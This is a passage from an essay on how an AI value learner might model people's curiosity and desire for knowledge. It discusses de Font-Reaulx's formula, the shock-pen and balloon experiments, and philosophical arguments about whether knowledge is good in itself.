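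The outcome $o$ can also be knowing something. Suppose Miriam wonders whether the clinic opens on Saturday. If she doesn't know, she will go anyway, with a 50% chance of a wasted trip. A wasted trip is worth −6 points to her, so the expected value of going is −3. If she knows, she won't waste the trip, so the impact of knowing is 0 − (−3) = 3 points. If she also values knowing in itself at 1 point, its total value is 4 points.

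If Miriam cancels her plans, the impact disappears and knowing the clinic's opening hours is worth only 1 point. A learner that recorded only the total could not predict this drop. It would go on telling her the hours if it had put all 4 points into $r$, and it would say nothing while she was still a little curious if it had put them all into impact. Separating the two could also help the learner predict which questions she will want answered before she asks any of them. This is de Font-Reaulx's main reason for proposing the split, since people care about far more than they ever show in their behaviour.

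De Font-Reaulx is a little hard on inverse reinforcement learning. Versions that model planning do separate immediate reward from later value, so they could explain Miriam's injection by a reward for staying well. But this works only if their model of the world includes the flu, and even then a reward for being vaccinated might fit her choices equally well. The new formula doesn't remove that ambiguity, but it lets the learner represent the reason for her choice once it has other evidence.

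Modelling curiosity also requires more outcomes than the formula suggests. If Miriam wants to know because not knowing worries her, then feeling calm is one of the outcomes $x$, and a walk might calm her as well as an answer would. Working something out and being told it are also different outcomes, and each needs its own $r$.

De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a system should do when a preference rests on a false belief, such as when someone smokes because they think it is harmless. A gambler who pays for last week's lottery numbers because they think the numbers help predict the next draw poses the same problem. An assistant could reasonably explain that past numbers don't help, then see whether the gambler still wants them.

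### Values in the questions people ask

The formula starts from a list of outcomes and assigns each a value for how much the person cares about it. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that some of what people value lies in how they draw up the list. Her example is Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and is now an atheist. When Masha plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" rather than, say, "spicy or mild?" Aronowitz thinks Masha is ambivalent and in a sense still cares about the old distinction, whereas the usual view is that her values have changed and her habits of thought have not yet caught up.

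Part of the argument is that these divisions have causes other than a person's present goals. In one experiment that Aronowitz cites, French speakers watching films were more likely than German speakers to mark the start of a new event when someone changed direction, apparently because French tends to use a new verb there. Updating every division whenever goals change would also take a lot of mental work. So the way a person divides up the world can preserve old or borrowed concerns that aren't reflected in their current rewards.

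This matters for curiosity because every question divides up the possibilities. Suppose Masha checks whether a stew contains butter, though she will eat it either way. A learner that uses de Font-Reaulx's formula would find no impact, and would have to explain her checking as either the result of a small intrinsic reward for knowing or a leftover habit. On Aronowitz's account, the habit may itself be part of what Masha values. The learner shouldn't dismiss it as a mistake or assume that she wants a report on every meal.

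The French and German example is weak support for this, since nobody thinks French speakers care more about changes of direction. It shows that people divide up events for reasons unrelated to their goals, but Aronowitz's argument also requires that some of these divisions count as caring. Her other cases help a bit. Hamza wants to protect birds but chooses windows by the number of panes, though he knows the coating matters more. If he never thinks in terms that matter to birds, it is fair to wonder how much he cares about them. Zaid picks up his brother's bird-centred way of planning, and Aronowitz holds that this gives him some reason to start caring about birds, though she isn't sure others will agree. Without settling this, a value learner can treat the questions people keep asking as evidence about what they care about, and check before dismissing them.

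### Shocks, missed prizes and second thoughts

An assistant that satisfies people's urge to know may not be helping them if they would rather be rid of it. Hsee and Ruan tested the strength of this urge by leaving students to wait with ten pens, supposedly from an earlier experiment, that could give electric shocks of about 60 volts. One group saw five pens with red stickers, which gave a shock, and five with green stickers, which did not. The other group's pens all had yellow stickers, and the students knew only that some would give a shock. Each group had 27 students, according to Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good*. Students who knew what each pen did clicked about two red pens and one green, while those who didn't know clicked about five pens, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*.

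Chicago Booth Review's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* (2016) reports that students given pens of three colours clicked more of those with uncertain outcomes than of either other kind. In another experiment, students faced 48 buttons that each played the sound of either running water or fingernails on a chalkboard. They clicked about 39 when most of the buttons were unlabelled and 28 when most had labels. Those who clicked more felt worse afterwards.

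Hsee and Ruan (2016) conclude in *The Pandora Effect* that people have an inherent desire to resolve uncertainty, "independent of consequentialist considerations". The pen experiment is better evidence for the desire than for its independence from consequences. If half the yellow pens were live, five clicks would give about two and a half shocks on average, hardly more than the two that the other group chose knowingly. The other group's choice also suggests that some students were bored or wanted to find out what a shock felt like.

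Another experiment counts against the claim that consequences don't matter. People could click on blurred pictures to reveal unpleasant insects. Those who first had to predict how they would feel clicked less and ended up happier. But they still uncovered some insects, and being asked about their feelings may have just distracted them from the pictures.

Learning about a missed opportunity is a more ordinary way to feel bad. In FitzGibbon, Komiya and Murayama (2021), *The Lure of Counterfactual Curiosity*, players chose how many times to pump a balloon. Each pump added points, but if the balloon passed a random limit, it burst and earned nothing. After a successful round, players could ask to see the limit, which nearly always showed that they could have won more.

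In five experiments with 30 people each, players checked how much they had missed after 67% of successful rounds when looking was free and 44% when they had to wait 5 seconds. They paid 5 points to look only 18% of the time, though an average pump was worth 50. Looking made them feel worse, especially when they had missed more. It also made them slightly more reckless in the next round, which didn't improve their results on average.

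The players might have hoped to learn something about the limits, even though they had been told these were random. So FitzGibbon and colleagues gave 361 new people ten practice rounds and then one final round for money. Of the 216 whose balloon didn't burst, 71% accepted a 30-second wait to see what they had missed. On a scale from −200 to 200, mood fell by an average of 113 points among those who looked and 21 points among those who didn't. Because people chose whether to look, the groups may have differed in other ways, but the fall was again larger for those who had missed more.

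Even there, the information might have had some use later in life. FitzGibbon and Murayama (2022) point out in *Counterfactual curiosity* that learning how another choice would have turned out can help people make similar decisions. A player who learns that they stopped far too early may conclude that they are too cautious, though one random balloon is poor evidence of that.

In *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, Lau, Sakaki and colleagues (2026) analysed 38 people who played the same game in a brain scanner. They chose to look at the limit after 52% of successful rounds, and felt worse when they did. The caudate and a dopamine-rich part of the midbrain, both of which respond to the prospect of rewards such as food and money, were more active when people chose to look than when they chose not to. The nucleus accumbens, another area that responds to rewards, showed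 no clear difference during the choice. When the limit appeared, the caudate and the nucleus accumbens were more active if the news was worse, meaning that people had missed out on more.

These findings fit a distinction between *wanting*, the urge to seek something, and *liking*, the pleasure of getting it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued that dopamine drives wanting but not liking. People can want another cigarette without enjoying it, and the urge to see the balloon's limit may be similar. The scans don't prove this, because activity in these areas can have many causes and Lau and colleagues did not measure pleasure separately. Players also looked more often when each pump was worth more, but no more often when they had stopped early and so knew less about the limit. Lau and colleagues suggest that players may have wanted to check whether their choice had been reasonable.

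Feeling worse after looking does not show that looking was a mistake. A student who asks for an exam result and learns that they failed will be unhappy but may still be glad they asked. In the balloon game, people regretted stopping too early, but nobody asked them whether they also regretted looking. Someone can want the truth for its own sake and still dislike it. The model by Golman and colleagues allows for this because it treats curiosity and the pleasantness of thinking about a question as separate motives.

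An experimenter could test whether people endorse their curiosity by letting them decide, before the next round, whether to see the offer. People who would pay to remove it probably regard the urge as a nuisance, while those who would keep it, knowing how they felt last time, probably don't. An assistant could similarly let people switch off notifications in advance and note whether they do.

### Is knowledge good in itself?

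Many philosophers think that knowledge is worth having whether or not it leads to anything else. Aristotle opened the *Metaphysics* by claiming that all people naturally desire to know, and gave as evidence the delight they take in their senses even when these are of no use. W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that knowledge is good in itself. He asked readers to compare two worlds with equal virtue and pleasure, where people in one understand the laws of nature far better than people in the other. Most readers prefer the world with greater understanding, and neither pleasure nor virtue can explain that preference.

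Robert Nozick's 1974 *experience machine* thought experiment supports the same conclusion. The machine would give its users a lifetime of wonderful but illusory experiences. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about being in touch with the truth as well as about feeling good. But they might also refuse because they care about actually doing things, or because they distrust the machine.

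A hedonist, who holds that only pleasure is good in itself, can reply that these judgments are unreliable. Knowledge is so often useful and enjoyable that people may be unable to imagine it being neither, and may prefer Ross's first world out of habit. Trivial knowledge is a harder problem for the view that knowledge is good in itself. Ernest Sosa describes somebody on a beach counting the grains in a handful of sand. The person learns a new truth, but it hardly seems worth having. If knowledge as such were good, the count should be worth at least a little. Defenders can accept that it is, or say that only knowledge of important things, or real understanding, is good in itself. The second reply seems more natural, but it needs an account of importance that doesn't depend on usefulness.

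On that view, the philosophical case is weakest for the kind of information used in most of the experiments. Learning the result of a 20-cent lottery a few seconds early is about as important as counting grains of sand. Ross's argument gives a stronger reason to help people understand the world than to satisfy every urge to find something out.

A value learner that models one person needs to know what that person cares about, and people can want things for their own sake that no philosopher would call valuable. Whether knowledge is good in itself matters more when the person is torn, or when the learner has little evidence and must start from a default. If knowledge is good in itself, an assistant has a reason to lean towards explaining things; otherwise it should explain only when somebody wants or needs the explanation.

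### Keeping both possibilities open

A learner doesn't have to pick one motive in advance. It can keep a term for each and stay unsure of their sizes:

$$U(a) = G(a) + w_K\,K(a) + w_F\,F(a)$$

$G(a)$ is everything else that the person gains or loses from action $a$, including time and effort. $K(a)$ is 1 if they end up knowing the answer, $F(a)$ is 1 if they work it out themselves, and each is 0 otherwise. The three versions of Lena have weights $(w_K, w_F)$ of (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 8).

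If the assistant considers all three equally likely, its best choice without asking is to repair the bicycle and explain, which averages 10.3 points. A reliable answer from Lena would raise the average to 12, so asking is worth about 1.7 points, by the same calculation that gave the value of a doctor's test. If being asked annoys her enough to subtract half a point, the assistant should still ask. But if it is 90% sure that she only wants a quiet bicycle, with the rest split evenly, asking is worth only 0.3 points. That is less than the half point lost to annoyance, so it should just book the repair.

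But people don't always know their own motives. If Lena picks the right description only two times in three, and her errors are evenly split, the question is worth less than 0.6 points when all three motives are equally likely. It may help to ask about a particular case, such as "Shall I tell you what it was?", because she can answer that without having to explain her curiosity.

The learner could also watch Lena's choices and vary one thing at a time, as in the two-box tests, but this can take a lot of data. Suppose she chooses repeatedly between two options that are equally good, except that only one reveals an answer. Under the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$, she picks the revealing one 50% of the time if the answer is worth nothing to her and 73% if it is worth 1 point. The learner needs about 45 such choices to tell these cases apart with a 5% chance of error either way. If the answer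 is worth 0.2 points, the learner needs about 1,100. It may have to start again for each kind of question, since people who want good news don't always want bad news. Tests that hide answers or charge for them also burden the person.

A learner that stays uncertain still faces the danger that Marklund and colleagues describe. Suppose it is 80% sure that reading reviews is a chore for Sam, worth −1 point an evening, but thinks there is a 20% chance that Sam loves it, worth 9 points. The average is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 9 = 1 point. This is the same wrong reward as in the earlier example, so an assistant that maximised the average would again fill every evening with reviews. Asking Sam once would be worth far more than the trouble, because the answer would affect so many evenings. The assistant could also limit how much it changes Sam's routine until Sam answers.

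The mixed model still can't distinguish a taste for information from a habit that produces the same choices in every situation. The wording of a question might also create the preference it is supposed to reveal, as seems to have happened in some of the lottery experiments. And the model leaves out motives that nobody thought to include, such as wanting to impress a friend who repairs bicycles.

An assistant also influences what people become curious about. If it keeps mentioning bearings and gear ratios, Lena may start to sort her cycling problems into those categories, much as Zaid picked up his brother's interest in birds. She may come to enjoy it, which could be good. But if the learner then treats her new questions as evidence of what she wanted all along, it will mistake its own influence for her taste. It would do better to record the questions she asked before it made any suggestions,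 and to give those more weight.
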